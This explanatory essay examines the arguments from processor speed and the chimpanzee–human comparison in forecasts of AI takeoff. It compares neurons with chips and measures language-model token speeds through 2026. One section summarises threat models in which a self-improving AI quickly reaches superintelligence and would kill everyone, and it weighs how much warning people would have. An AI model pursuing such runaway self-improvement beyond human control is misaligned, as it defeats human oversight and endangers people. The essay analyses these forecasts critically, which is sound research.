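# Evolution, computing speed and the chimpanzee–human comparison in forecasts of AI

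## Two arguments from speed and evolution

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from the human brain, the most capable general intelligence that nature has produced. Two comparisons with it recur in the debate over how quickly machines might go from matching people to far surpassing them. According to the speed argument, a machine that thought as well as a person might also think enormously faster, because the electronic switches in a computer chip work millions of times faster than nerve cells. According to the chimpanzee argument, a fairly small change to an AI system might have enormous effects, because humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and mostly the same genes, yet only humans have gone to the moon.

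Both arguments bear on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether takeoff would last days or decades, and how smooth it would be. The arguments draw on neuroscience, evolutionary biology and computer engineering, so some terms need defining first.

### Brains, chips and trained networks

A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, or nerve cells. Neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that travel down a cell's output fibre to its synapses. Synapses are the junctions where one neuron makes the next more or less likely to fire. A neuron that fires 200 times per second fires at 200 hertz (Hz).

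A transistor is an electronic switch, and a modern chip contains billions of them. A timing signal keeps them in step. The chip's clock rate is the number of timing cycles per second, which is in the billions (gigahertz, GHz) for ordinary processors. Computing work is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A chip with many arithmetic units can finish thousands of FLOP in one clock cycle, so a high FLOP/s figure does not imply a high clock rate.

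Work is serial when each step needs the result of the one before, and parallel when steps can happen at the same time. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed would be only slightly faster than one. Speeding up the searcher raises serial speed (dependent steps per second), while adding searchers raises throughput (total work per second). Brains have low serial speed and huge throughput. The chips behind current AI also get most of their power from parallel work. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, describes the graphics processing unit (GPU) as a chip that performs many calculations at once.

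Those chips run a neural network, which takes its name and a loose idea from biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes layers of connected nodes, which engineers call "neurons", with a number called a weight for the strength of each connection. The likeness is limited, because an artificial neuron in today's language models is a number that the chip calculates rather than a cell that fires.

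Training sets the network's weights. The network makes a prediction, a formula scores the error (the "loss"), and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Math for AI Safety* (2026) gives this update as a one-line rule, which in standard notation is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L the loss, ∇L the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η the size of the adjustment. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one; "unbelievable" might break into "un", "believe" and "able". A language model typically writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so some of the work is serial even on a highly parallel chip.

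Brains evolved through natural selection, in which organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and variants that leave more surviving offspring become more common. This process changes brains between generations, through genes, whereas gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single network directly within one training run.

### The speed argument

Nobody has an official version of the argument, but it needs roughly these premises:

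1. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second.
2. A processor runs at billions of cycles per second, some ten million times faster.
3. A machine could do human-quality thinking without needing so many extra steps in sequence that this advantage disappears.
4. A mind that did human-quality thinking thousands or millions of times faster than people do would out-think them.

Conclusion: AI that matches human thinking in quality will out-think humans by a wide margin.

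The premises about the speeds of neurons and processors can be checked by measurement. Bostrom gives the usual figures, 200 Hz for neurons and about 2 GHz for processors, in a passage of his book that appears as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Only the inferences from faster parts to faster thinking, and from faster thinking to better thinking, are contentious.

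Bostrom's inference is narrower than the list above. He argues that because neurons are slow, the brain must rely on massive parallelism and cannot quickly perform a long sequence of operations that depend on one another. Anything a brain does in under a second cannot take much more than a hundred sequential steps. Many important algorithms cannot be split into parallel pieces, so a machine that combined brain-like pattern recognition with fast serial processing would have an ability that brains lack. This argument does not require the machine to think ten million times faster than a brain, or faster by any particular factor.

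Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has done more than most to spread both arguments, went further in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He suspected that the brain uses its parallelism mostly to look up stored answers, as a workaround for slow parts, and that a mid-sized computer cluster could do high-grade thinking at far more than human serial speed even with less total computing power. One commenter under the post called this "patently false" and likened the brain's parallel processing to that of a GPU. A fast serial machine can do without the parallelism if it is only a workaround, but if thinking consists of that parallel processing, the machine has to do it too, and throughput may limit it.

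The most recent well-known version comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, allows a thousand sequential transistor operations per spike and still concludes that thinking could run 10,000 times faster than a human's. They present this as a claim about what is physically possible on existing hardware, and say explicitly that they are not estimating what it takes to simulate a neuron in full. That makes the claim easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. Someone could accept it and still expect the first AI of human quality to be slow, because its designers had found only a very roundabout way to produce each thought.

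### The chimpanzee argument

This one has more premises, and they come from more places:

1. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts.
2. Few genetic changes separate the two species.
3. Humans have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees do.
4. The changes to the brain explain the difference in power.
5. AI ability responds to changes in size and design in something like the way brain ability did.

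Conclusion: a modest change to an AI system could bring a sudden and very large gain in what it can do.

The biological claims have reasonable support. Wnuk (2015), in *Brain Evolution*, gives the threefold difference in brain size. According to a Macmillan biology textbook, a shift in developmental timing, of the kind that might separate humans from other apes, could conceivably need only a few changes to regulatory switches in the genome. The textbook also attributes our species' technological achievements and dominion over the planet to large brains. In a talk printed in a Terasem journal, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2007) counted three changes between humans and their primate ancestors, which together came to only a few tens of thousands of bytes of information.

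Yudkowsky and Soares use the idea of a threshold to explain why a small change could have a large effect. Another page of their supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, uses the example of a nuclear reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split further atoms. If each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more, the reaction dies out; if slightly more than one, it grows, with no new mechanism needed. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the figures for the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The multiplication factor was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Without the small share of neutrons that are released late, the same factor would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy, which is fair,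 since the example shows only that thresholds exist in physics. Evidence that intelligence has one has to come from the comparison between humans and other apes.

He has also been more guarded about the chimpanzee–human comparison than his reputation suggests. In *Hard Takeoff* he wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees, "who share 95% of our DNA", only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, because the two lineages separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to accumulate. In the 2013 paper he wrote that the difference in brain size "tells us very little". He argued that if quadrupling the size of an early hominid's brain had been enough to produce a human, natural selection would probably have done so much sooner, since organ size can change quickly under strong selection. He concluded that most of the difference must lie in the brain's algorithms.

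The supplement leans toward size instead, describing the human brain as basically a larger, slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. If size made the difference, an AI company could cross the threshold by buying more chips, but if design did, someone has to find the better design first, and the three-to-one ratio is irrelevant. Yudkowsky and Soares say a model three or four times larger might be enough, or it might take a new architecture and a decade of science. They also concede that language and science, which may have been thresholds for our ancestors, need not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning.

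### Three rates

Much of the confusion around these arguments comes from the word "fast", which people apply to at least three different things.

Switching speed is how often a component can change state, as measured by a neuron's firing rate or a chip's clock rate. Thinking speed is how long a whole system takes to finish a piece of mental work, such as recognising a face or proving a theorem. The rate of improvement is how quickly a series of systems gets better, such as successive species or AI models. The speed of evolution is a rate of improvement, not a switching speed, so dividing a clock rate by it gives no meaningful ratio.

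A simple formula connects switching speed with thinking speed: the time a task takes is the number of steps that must happen in sequence divided by the number of such steps per second. Suppose a brain recognises a face in 100 sequential steps at 200 per second, which takes half a second. A 2 GHz chip that also needed 100 steps, at one per cycle, would finish in 50 billionths of a second, ten million times sooner. If its program needed a billion sequential cycles, the chip would take half a second, as long as the brain. The ratio of switching speeds is the same in both cases, but the number of steps differs and can't be worked out from the clock rate.

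Inferring a rate of improvement from either speed is harder still. Chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons, but that ratio can't be used to convert the very roughly five million years hominid brains took to reach their present size into six months for equivalent progress in AI. The pace of natural selection depends on how long a generation lasts, how much useful variation arises and how strongly the environment favours it, and doubling the firing rate of every hominid neuron would not have directly changed any of these. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper observes that the dominant species on the planet is not the one with the fastest neurons. AI research can also advance without faster chips. Yudkowsky in 2008 and Bostrom in 2014 both used 2 GHz as their figure for a processor, although the deep-learning revolution took place between those dates.

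Kurzweil has given one ratio for speed and another for evolution. In *The Singularity*, a talk from the early 2000s, he said that the brain's electrochemical signalling is ten million times slower than electronics, but that the brain makes up for it by doing a hundred trillion things simultaneously. At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that technology evolves at least a million times faster than *Homo sapiens* does. The first figure compares switching speeds and the second compares rates of improvement, so neither supports the other, and it is a coincidence that both are in the millions. His broader theory makes them easier to confuse, because the "Law of Accelerating Returns", as described in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, treats living things and computers as products of one kind of evolutionary process whose pace keeps increasing.

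Thinking speed could affect the rate of improvement if AI systems do the AI research. *Hard Takeoff* argues that under a constant outside pressure, such as natural selection, ability grows in proportion to time (y = mt). If ability itself drives the improvement, then dy/dt = my, and growth is exponential, like a bond whose interest buys more bonds. Another commenter pointed out that this doesn't establish how fast ability would grow, because m can take any value, and with a small enough m the exponential growth takes centuries.

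### Who relies on them, and what depends on the answer

Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky have each used both comparisons. Kurzweil treats them as part of a long acceleration from DNA to computers. Bostrom argues that small changes in brain volume and wiring had major consequences among the apes, so the much greater changes possible in machines will probably have even more profound ones. He lists component speed first among those changes. Yudkowsky set out both comparisons at length in his late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which is preserved in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected exchange, and he and Soares presented them to general readers in 2025. The best-known opponent on takeoff is now the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose reply to the chimpanzee argument depends on what evolution was selecting for. His disagreement is one of degree, since he still gave a fast takeoff about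 one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The practical question is how much warning people would get. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky describes one future in which AI takes over a growing share of the world's mental work and the economy's doubling time falls to between a month and a year. That would be very disruptive, but it would leave people some chance to react. In the future he thinks more likely, an AI begins improving itself and does not level off, and the time from there to superintelligence might be years, months, days or seconds. He uses the speed argument to defend including seconds, since at billions of operations per second, a great many events can happen in sequence within one second.

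Yudkowsky and Soares say that their central claim, that a superintelligence built by anyone would kill everyone, does not depend on a fast takeoff. Speed matters to them because it affects when people would have to act. If AI ability can jump at a threshold nobody knows how to locate, waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything could leave almost no time to act. If ability climbs smoothly and slowly, people will see much of what is going wrong in earlier, weaker systems while there is still time to correct it.

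## Where the "millions of times faster than neurons" figure comes from

The figure comes from dividing Bostrom's 2 GHz for a processor by his 200 Hz for a neuron, which gives ten million. The same passage, as reprinted by AI Impacts, also compares signal speeds, though people quote this ratio less often. Nerve fibres carry spikes at 120 metres per second at most, while an optical link carries signals at the speed of light, 300 million metres per second, which is 2.5 million times faster.

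Bostrom uses the second ratio to compare how large a brain and an electronic system could be. If every part of a system must be able to send a signal to every other part and get an answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. A spike travels only 60 centimetres in that time, so a brain that met this condition could fill no more than about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system could fill about 600 million cubic kilometres, roughly the volume of a dwarf planet.

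The figure of ten million depends on which firing rate is used. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on the physics of computing in brains and chips, puts the top firing rate near 1,000 Hz and computer clocks near 1 GHz, a ratio of one million. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey of the evidence written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites recordings in which some human neurons averaged 338 spikes per second when firing at their fastest. But Carlsmith puts the average across the whole brain at only 0.1 to 1 spike per second, mainly because spikes use so much energy. By one estimate he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the entire brain normally consumes.

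A neuron's average firing rate measures how busy it is, not how soon one step can follow another. A neuron that has been silent for ten seconds can still respond within milliseconds. Dividing 2 GHz by the average rate, which would make chips billions of times faster, is therefore a poor comparison of speed. Cannell's working figure is about 10 milliseconds per step, the time a group of neurons takes to gather a few spikes and pass on a result. That is 100 steps per second, so Bostrom's 200 Hz is a fair choice to within a factor of a few.

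### A thousand operations per spike

Yudkowsky and Soares calculate their 10,000-fold speed-up by comparing a transistor that switches a billion times per second with a fast neuron that spikes a hundred times per second. The ratio is again ten million to one, and they divide it by 1,000 because they allow 1,000 operations per spike.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes hundreds of transistors for each neuron, changing state 1,000 times in sequence. The allowance limits only the number of sequential steps, so any number of transistors can work in parallel. Some critics instead took it to mean a thousand transistors' worth of work in total. That would be far too little, since a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has roughly 5,000 logic gates, with about four transistors in each simple gate.

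The supplement starts with a toy brain to arrive at the allowance. In this brain, one bank of transistors records which neurons are firing, and fixed circuitry computes which will fire next. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this as too crude because real spikes vary in how they rise and fade, and because a brain with fixed rules could not learn. They therefore imagine a pulse whose strength changes along its route through 999 interactions, each depending on the one before. Even then, 10,000 such chains would fit between two spikes.

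Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this covers the information a spike carries, but not the neuron's "decision" whether to fire. They know of no consensus on how many transistors that decision would take, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in sequence. They explain that the 10,000 figure concerns what physics permits, not what a full simulation would require, but they still need this guess, because a machine that does human-style thinking must somehow do whatever work the decision does. Experiments on single neurons offer a way to check this guess.

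### What a neuron does before it fires

The amount of work done per spike or per clock cycle varies. Processors with the same clock rate can take different amounts of time to do the same task, so the University of Vermont's *Basic performance metrics* (2025) warns against judging them by clock rate alone. A neuron typically receives signals through 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and in the simplest textbook model it adds these signals and fires when the total passes a threshold.

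Real neurons do more than add up their inputs. Most synapses sit on dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals, and the effect of one synapse can depend on activity at nearby synapses. NMDA receptors, molecules found at many synapses, cause much of this interaction because the current they let through depends on the voltage that nearby synapses have produced. Neurons also pass voltages directly through electrical contacts and release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue. Carlsmith notes recent evidence that even the spike may not be a purely all-or-nothing signal.

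In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published a way of measuring this complexity. Their paper is also the first chapter of Beniaguev's thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). They fed random spikes to a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex for about 200 hours of simulated time, and trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the neuron would fire. A network with one hidden unit was enough for the textbook neuron, but the realistic neuron took five to eight layers. The first network to pass their accuracy test had seven layers, each 128 units wide, and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a single layer of 128 units was enough.

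The size of the network in this result partly reflected its design, although people often cite the result as proof that one neuron is equivalent to a deep network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) matched the same simulated neuron with a model that keeps about 20 slowly fading memory values. This model needed about 53,000 adjustable numbers to pass the test, or 8,000 in a version that first groups neighbouring synapses into branches, compared with some ten million for the 2021 design. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) joins such units into larger networks, for example with 1,024 of them in the main layer.

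The steps that must happen in sequence can be counted for the smaller model, which has 1,278 inputs. A chip with enough circuitry can weight all the inputs at once, then add them in pairs, add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 11 rounds. Counting the other stages in the same way gives a chain of very roughly 30 arithmetic operations for each simulated millisecond. At eight clock cycles per operation, that is 240 cycles per millisecond, or 2,400 in the hundredth of a second between spikes at 100 Hz. By this count, Yudkowsky and Soares's allowance was too small by a factor of two or three, which reduces their 10,000 to about 4,000. The count covers one simulated rat neuron that does not learn, and leaves out the time signals take to travel between neurons. Still, the result is much closer to their guess than to their critics' belief that the allowance was wildly wrong.

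Running the ten-million-number network every millisecond for each of 100 billion neurons would take about 10²¹ multiplications per second, while the 8,000-number version would take a little under 10¹⁸. The two differ more than a thousandfold in multiplications per second, but their longest chains of dependent steps are only slightly different in length. The complexity of neurons is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a machine could think with little computation, but only a weak one to the claim that it could think quickly.

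### How much computing the brain does

Carlsmith's main method starts from quantities that neuroscientists can roughly estimate. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and if each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive every second. Allowing for the computation needed to model each arrival, the firing of neurons, and learning, he finds totals of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He also considers how much computation it takes to replace one part of the system, such as the retina, and the physical limits on how much computation the brain could do with the energy it uses.

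Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a million billion operations per second, is more likely than not to be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He also cites estimates as high as 10⁴³ FLOP/s, which Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave in 2008 for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules. Simulating every neuron with the networks described above would also take more computing power than Carlsmith's range, but those networks do all their arithmetic every millisecond whether or not any spikes arrive, and they reproduce spike times more exactly than a given task may require.

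Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, asks readers to treat these numbers as tentative, with good reason. Neuroscientists have known the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, models of the worm could reproduce some specific behaviours, but this progress does little to settle how much detail a simulation of a human brain would need.

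If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chip has almost no advantage in throughput. The AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, pointed out that NVIDIA's H100, a GPU released in 2022, performs about that many. It draws 700 watts, while the brain runs on 20, so the brain is about 35 times as energy-efficient.

The same chip can be ten million times faster by one measure and no faster by the other because it has far fewer parts working at once than the brain does. At 1.755 GHz, an H100 reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by doing about 560,000 operations per cycle. The brain has at least a hundred trillion synapses, and each handles about one spike per second or less.

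Erdil recommends comparing minds by throughput and ignoring clock rates. By his figures, all living people together perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, and he would call AI faster than humanity, in one important sense, once AI systems performed far more than that. Throughput is a sensible way to compare the total thinking done by two populations, but it doesn't show how soon one mind can finish one problem.

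Running a brain model faster requires proportionally more throughput. A model that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to keep pace with a person needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s to run 10,000 times faster. That is the full arithmetic capacity of 10,000 H100s, which together draw seven megawatts. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the same speedup would take a million H100s and 700 megawatts. People could build machines this large if arithmetic were the only obstacle.

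### Heat, memory and distance

Faster switching produces more heat. Cannell estimates that an artificial brain as efficient as a real one would use about 10 watts at 1 kHz, 10 kilowatts at 1 MHz (a million cycles per second) and 10 megawatts at 1 GHz. The 1 GHz version would be far hotter than the surface of the sun if it were packed into the volume of a human head. Heat also limited ordinary processors, though less severely. Around 2005, Intel's Pentium line reached nearly 4 GHz and could go no faster without complicated changes to its cooling, although the press had been predicting 10 to 20 GHz.

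Memory is a tighter limit for existing machines. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, whereas a GPU keeps most of its data outside the chip and has to fetch it. According to Erdil, even the nearest cache on NVIDIA's A100, a small store on the chip itself, takes about 30 clock cycles to respond. Fetching data from further away also uses energy. Cannell calculates that moving 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic data over the three centimetres between a GPU and its main memory uses about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times per second would require 300 kilowatts.

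Cannell estimates that a single GPU can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized circuit at the brain's speed but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the circuit, and they could then run 1,000 copies of it in parallel. This increases total throughput, but each copy still thinks at roughly the speed of a person. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* similarly lists memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal-sized brains, ahead of raw processing power.

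An engineer who works on AI chips, replying under Erdil's post, proposed avoiding the memory problem by giving every connection in a network its own multiplying circuit, so that the connection strengths, or weights, would not have to move. The engineer estimated that a language model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 and could run one to two million times faster than the brain.

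Erdil scaled the idea up to the size of a brain. A chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Even at the speed of light, a timing signal would take 3.3 millionths of a second to cross one kilometre, which limits the clock to about 300 kHz. That is only 300 times the engineer's figure of 1 kHz for the brain, and a design that needed several crossings per tick would be even slower.

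The engineer replied that nobody would build such a machine as a single chip with a single clock. Instead, about 10,000 chips could each run on their own fast clock and exchange data through optical links, with work moving through them as on an assembly line. Erdil asked whether this would much reduce the delay before any one result came out. He had a point, since an assembly line turns out cars more often without building any one car sooner. In a later example, the engineer assumed that signals would travel only one metre in total, which is hard to reconcile with square kilometres of silicon.

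How much distance matters depends on how often a thought has to cross the whole machine, and the brain's wiring suggests that most signals stay local. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, whose estimate Cannell cites, put the average connection in the brain at about a millimetre, on the order of a hundredth of the brain's width. In a machine one kilometre across with the same proportions, an average connection would be about ten metres long. Light covers ten metres in 33 billionths of a second, 30,000 times shorter than the millisecond between spikes at 1 kHz. Thoughts that used the long connections would still be slower. So for a machine of this size, signal delay alone would limit the speed-up to somewhere between 300 and 30,000 times, depending on the thought. Packing the chips more tightly would raise both figures, until the chips were too dense to cool.

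### Is the brain slow for a good reason?

Cannell thinks the brain is slow because evolution favored saving energy over speed. Neurons work at about 70 millivolts, and he calculates that electronic switches at voltages that low could still run at megahertz rates, a thousand times faster than neurons. With a fixed supply of power, a system can have a larger memory if it works through it more slowly. A creature that learns has to store a lifetime of experience, so a huge, slow memory serves it better than a small, fast one.

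Because the brain is slow, it has to do a lot in each step. People can recognise a complex scene in a second or less, and Cannell, like Bostrom, estimates that the brain takes at most about a hundred steps in that time. He infers that its circuits already use close to the fewest steps possible. He concludes that no superintelligence on conventional hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock rate.

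This limits only how far a cleverer design could reduce the number of steps. It does not refute the speed argument, because an artificial brain with a faster clock could still think much faster than a person. The evidence is also narrow, coming mostly from vision, which evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine. Cannell grants that the brain is probably inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel describes several of the essay's claims as radical.

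Cannell's larger concern is takeoff. He estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limits on energy efficiency for its size, and that GPUs are within a factor of ten to a hundred of theirs. If so, machines that matched the brain would have little room for a sudden leap through better conventional hardware. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than those limits allow, chips could improve about a millionfold after AI first matched people, and an AI that designed chips might make those improvements quickly.

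Defenders of the speed argument answer that efficiency isn't the only thing that matters, because a machine can use more power. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts of heat per cubic centimetre of silicon, if the silicon is a millimetre thick. That is 100,000 times as much as the brain, which gives off about a hundredth of a watt per cubic centimetre. The usual way to use extra power in a chip is to raise the clock rate. On this view, the brain runs far slower than its computations would allow, and anyone who got those computations working in silicon could speed them up enormously.

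The figure of 100,000 overstates the chip's advantage because it counts only the volume of the silicon, and the heatsink, fan and separate memory take up far more room. Chips also use more energy per operation than the brain does. If the H100's 35-fold disadvantage is typical, a chip with 100,000 times the brain's power per cubic centimetre performs only about 3,000 times as many operations in the same volume. Still, Cannell's analysis doesn't rule out supplying more power to gain speed. By his numbers, an artificial brain as efficient as a real one could run 10,000 times faster than a person on about 100 kilowatts, provided that its builders could spread it out enough to cool it without making the signal delays too long.

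The essayist Gwern points out in *LLMs can be faster* that no law of nature requires an AI of human ability to think at human speed, and recommends watching demonstrations of chips built for quick responses to get a sense of faster thinking. The engineer who replied to Erdil thought a million-fold speedup was physically possible with 2024 manufacturing technology, but did not expect anyone to build such a machine, because a company can earn much more from the same silicon and electricity by running slower systems that share hardware.

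## How fast AI systems think, measured step by step

A language model's thinking speed is easy to time because the model writes out its work one token at a time. Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024) uses this to test the speed argument. It adds up the delays between one token and the next on an A100, whose clock runs at up to 1.41 GHz, and calculates a speed of 50 tokens per second.

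### One token through the model

To write a token, a language model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and runs them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

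A layer can't start until the previous layer has finished, and a model can't generate a token until it has generated the one before. After writing "The patient has", for example, a model has to determine whether the next word is "no" before it can sensibly write the rest of the diagnosis.

Erdil assumed a large model with about 100 layers and at least two matrix multiplications in each that have to happen in sequence, or 200 in all. Even the smallest multiplication takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds, because of delays in reaching memory and in starting each operation. One that is large enough to keep most of the chip's arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds. That gives

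200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

The chip's clock ticks about 28 million times in those 20 milliseconds. If a matrix multiplication counts as one step, the chip completes 10,000 dependent steps per second, compared with about 100 for the brain on Cannell's figure. The two kinds of step differ too much for the ratio to be very meaningful, but a hundredfold lead is far smaller than the ten-millionfold lead that clock rates and firing rates suggest.

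The 100-microsecond figure depends partly on how companies choose to run their chips. If each multiplication took 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens per second. Most of the chip's arithmetic units would then be idle, and the chip would have to load the weights from memory faster than an ordinary GPU does.

### Many users at the same speed

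Erdil estimates that one pass through a leading model of early 2024 took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an H100 can do enough arithmetic for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, or 20 to 200 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each. Companies batch conversations so that the chip can fetch each block of weights once and use it for the whole batch. Adding a user raises the chip's total throughput but doesn't make anyone's next token arrive sooner.

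A model can read a long report much faster than it could write one. All the tokens of a question or a document exist before the model starts, so the chip can process them in parallel.

Adding chips doesn't necessarily speed up the model for a single user either. Cerebras (2026), a company that makes unusually large AI chips, explains why in an account of how it serves OpenAI's models. Engineers can split each layer across several GPUs, which shortens the arithmetic, but the GPUs must then exchange results at the end of every layer. Each extra GPU slows this exchange and leaves less arithmetic to divide further, so past a certain point adding GPUs makes the model slower.

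Speculative decoding avoids some of the waiting. A small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the whole draft in one parallel pass, keeping everything up to the first mistake. NVIDIA lists this as one use of its Groq 3 LPX, a chip for fast responses. The method saves the most time on predictable text, such as the routine parts of a computer program, because the small model predicts those correctly more often.

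### What has changed since 2024

Erdil's figure described GPUs serving many people at once fairly well, but specialised chips were soon much faster. Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* cites a demonstration in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters generated 1,500 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware and finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds.

Most of the gain came from moving less data. Chip makers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one. It has 900,000 processing cores with 44 gigabytes of memory right beside them, and can move 21 million billion bytes per second between the two, so it can read its entire memory in about two microseconds. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory at about 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

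Until 2026 the fastest services mostly ran models much weaker than the best. In 2025, for example, Cerebras reported 3,000 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI had released for anyone to download (insideHPC, *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model*, 2025). In February 2026 OpenAI began running a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens per second (Edwards, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, 2026). In May Cerebras reached 981 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights (VentureBeat, *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*).

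In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, at speeds of up to 750 tokens per second. The model is too big for one wafer, so each of several wafers holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. Cerebras says the model has the same weights and numerical precision as the standard version. At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, which is still more than a million cycles of a 1 GHz clock.

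AI models have also become faster on ordinary GPUs. In October 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, at up to eight times its standard speed on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that OpenAI had used its own models to improve the software that runs on these GPUs.

The standard services have hardly sped up. OpenAI describes 750 tokens per second as up to 14 times Sol's standard speed, which puts the standard speed at about 54, almost exactly Erdil's figure from two and a half years earlier. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a set of measurements by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives 103 tokens per second for Anthropic's leading model of November 2026.

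Price helps to explain this. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reports in *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster. The fast mode later slowed to about 70 tokens per second, compared with 40 for the standard service. SemiAnalysis staff bought it anyway, and at one point it made up 80% of their AI spending. Many of the firm's engineers refused to move to the next model, Opus 4.7, because it came without a fast mode.

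The table shows how long each system would take to write a 10,000-token chain of reasoning if it kept up the speed given.

| Model and chip | Date | Tokens per second | Time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate for a large model, A100 | January 2024 | 50 | 200 seconds |
| Llama 70B, Cerebras | 2025 | 1,500 | 6.7 seconds |
| gpt-oss-120b, Cerebras | August 2025 | 3,000 | 3.3 seconds |
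| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | May 2026 | 981 | 10 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras | August 2026 | 750 | 13 seconds |
| Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX | 2026 | 3,431 | 2.9 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard service | November 2026 | 103 | 97 seconds |

The 50-token system could write 30 such chains in the same 200 seconds if it served 30 users at once, or if 30 more chips each served one user. It would then match the 1,500-token system in throughput, but a person with one question would still wait more than three minutes for an answer that the faster system gives in under seven seconds. The gap doubles if the person has a second question that depends on the first answer.

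### How much faster it could get

The time an AI system takes to answer is the number of tokens times the number of sequential steps per token times the time per step. Gwern lists ten ways to cut delay further, most of which change one of these three factors.

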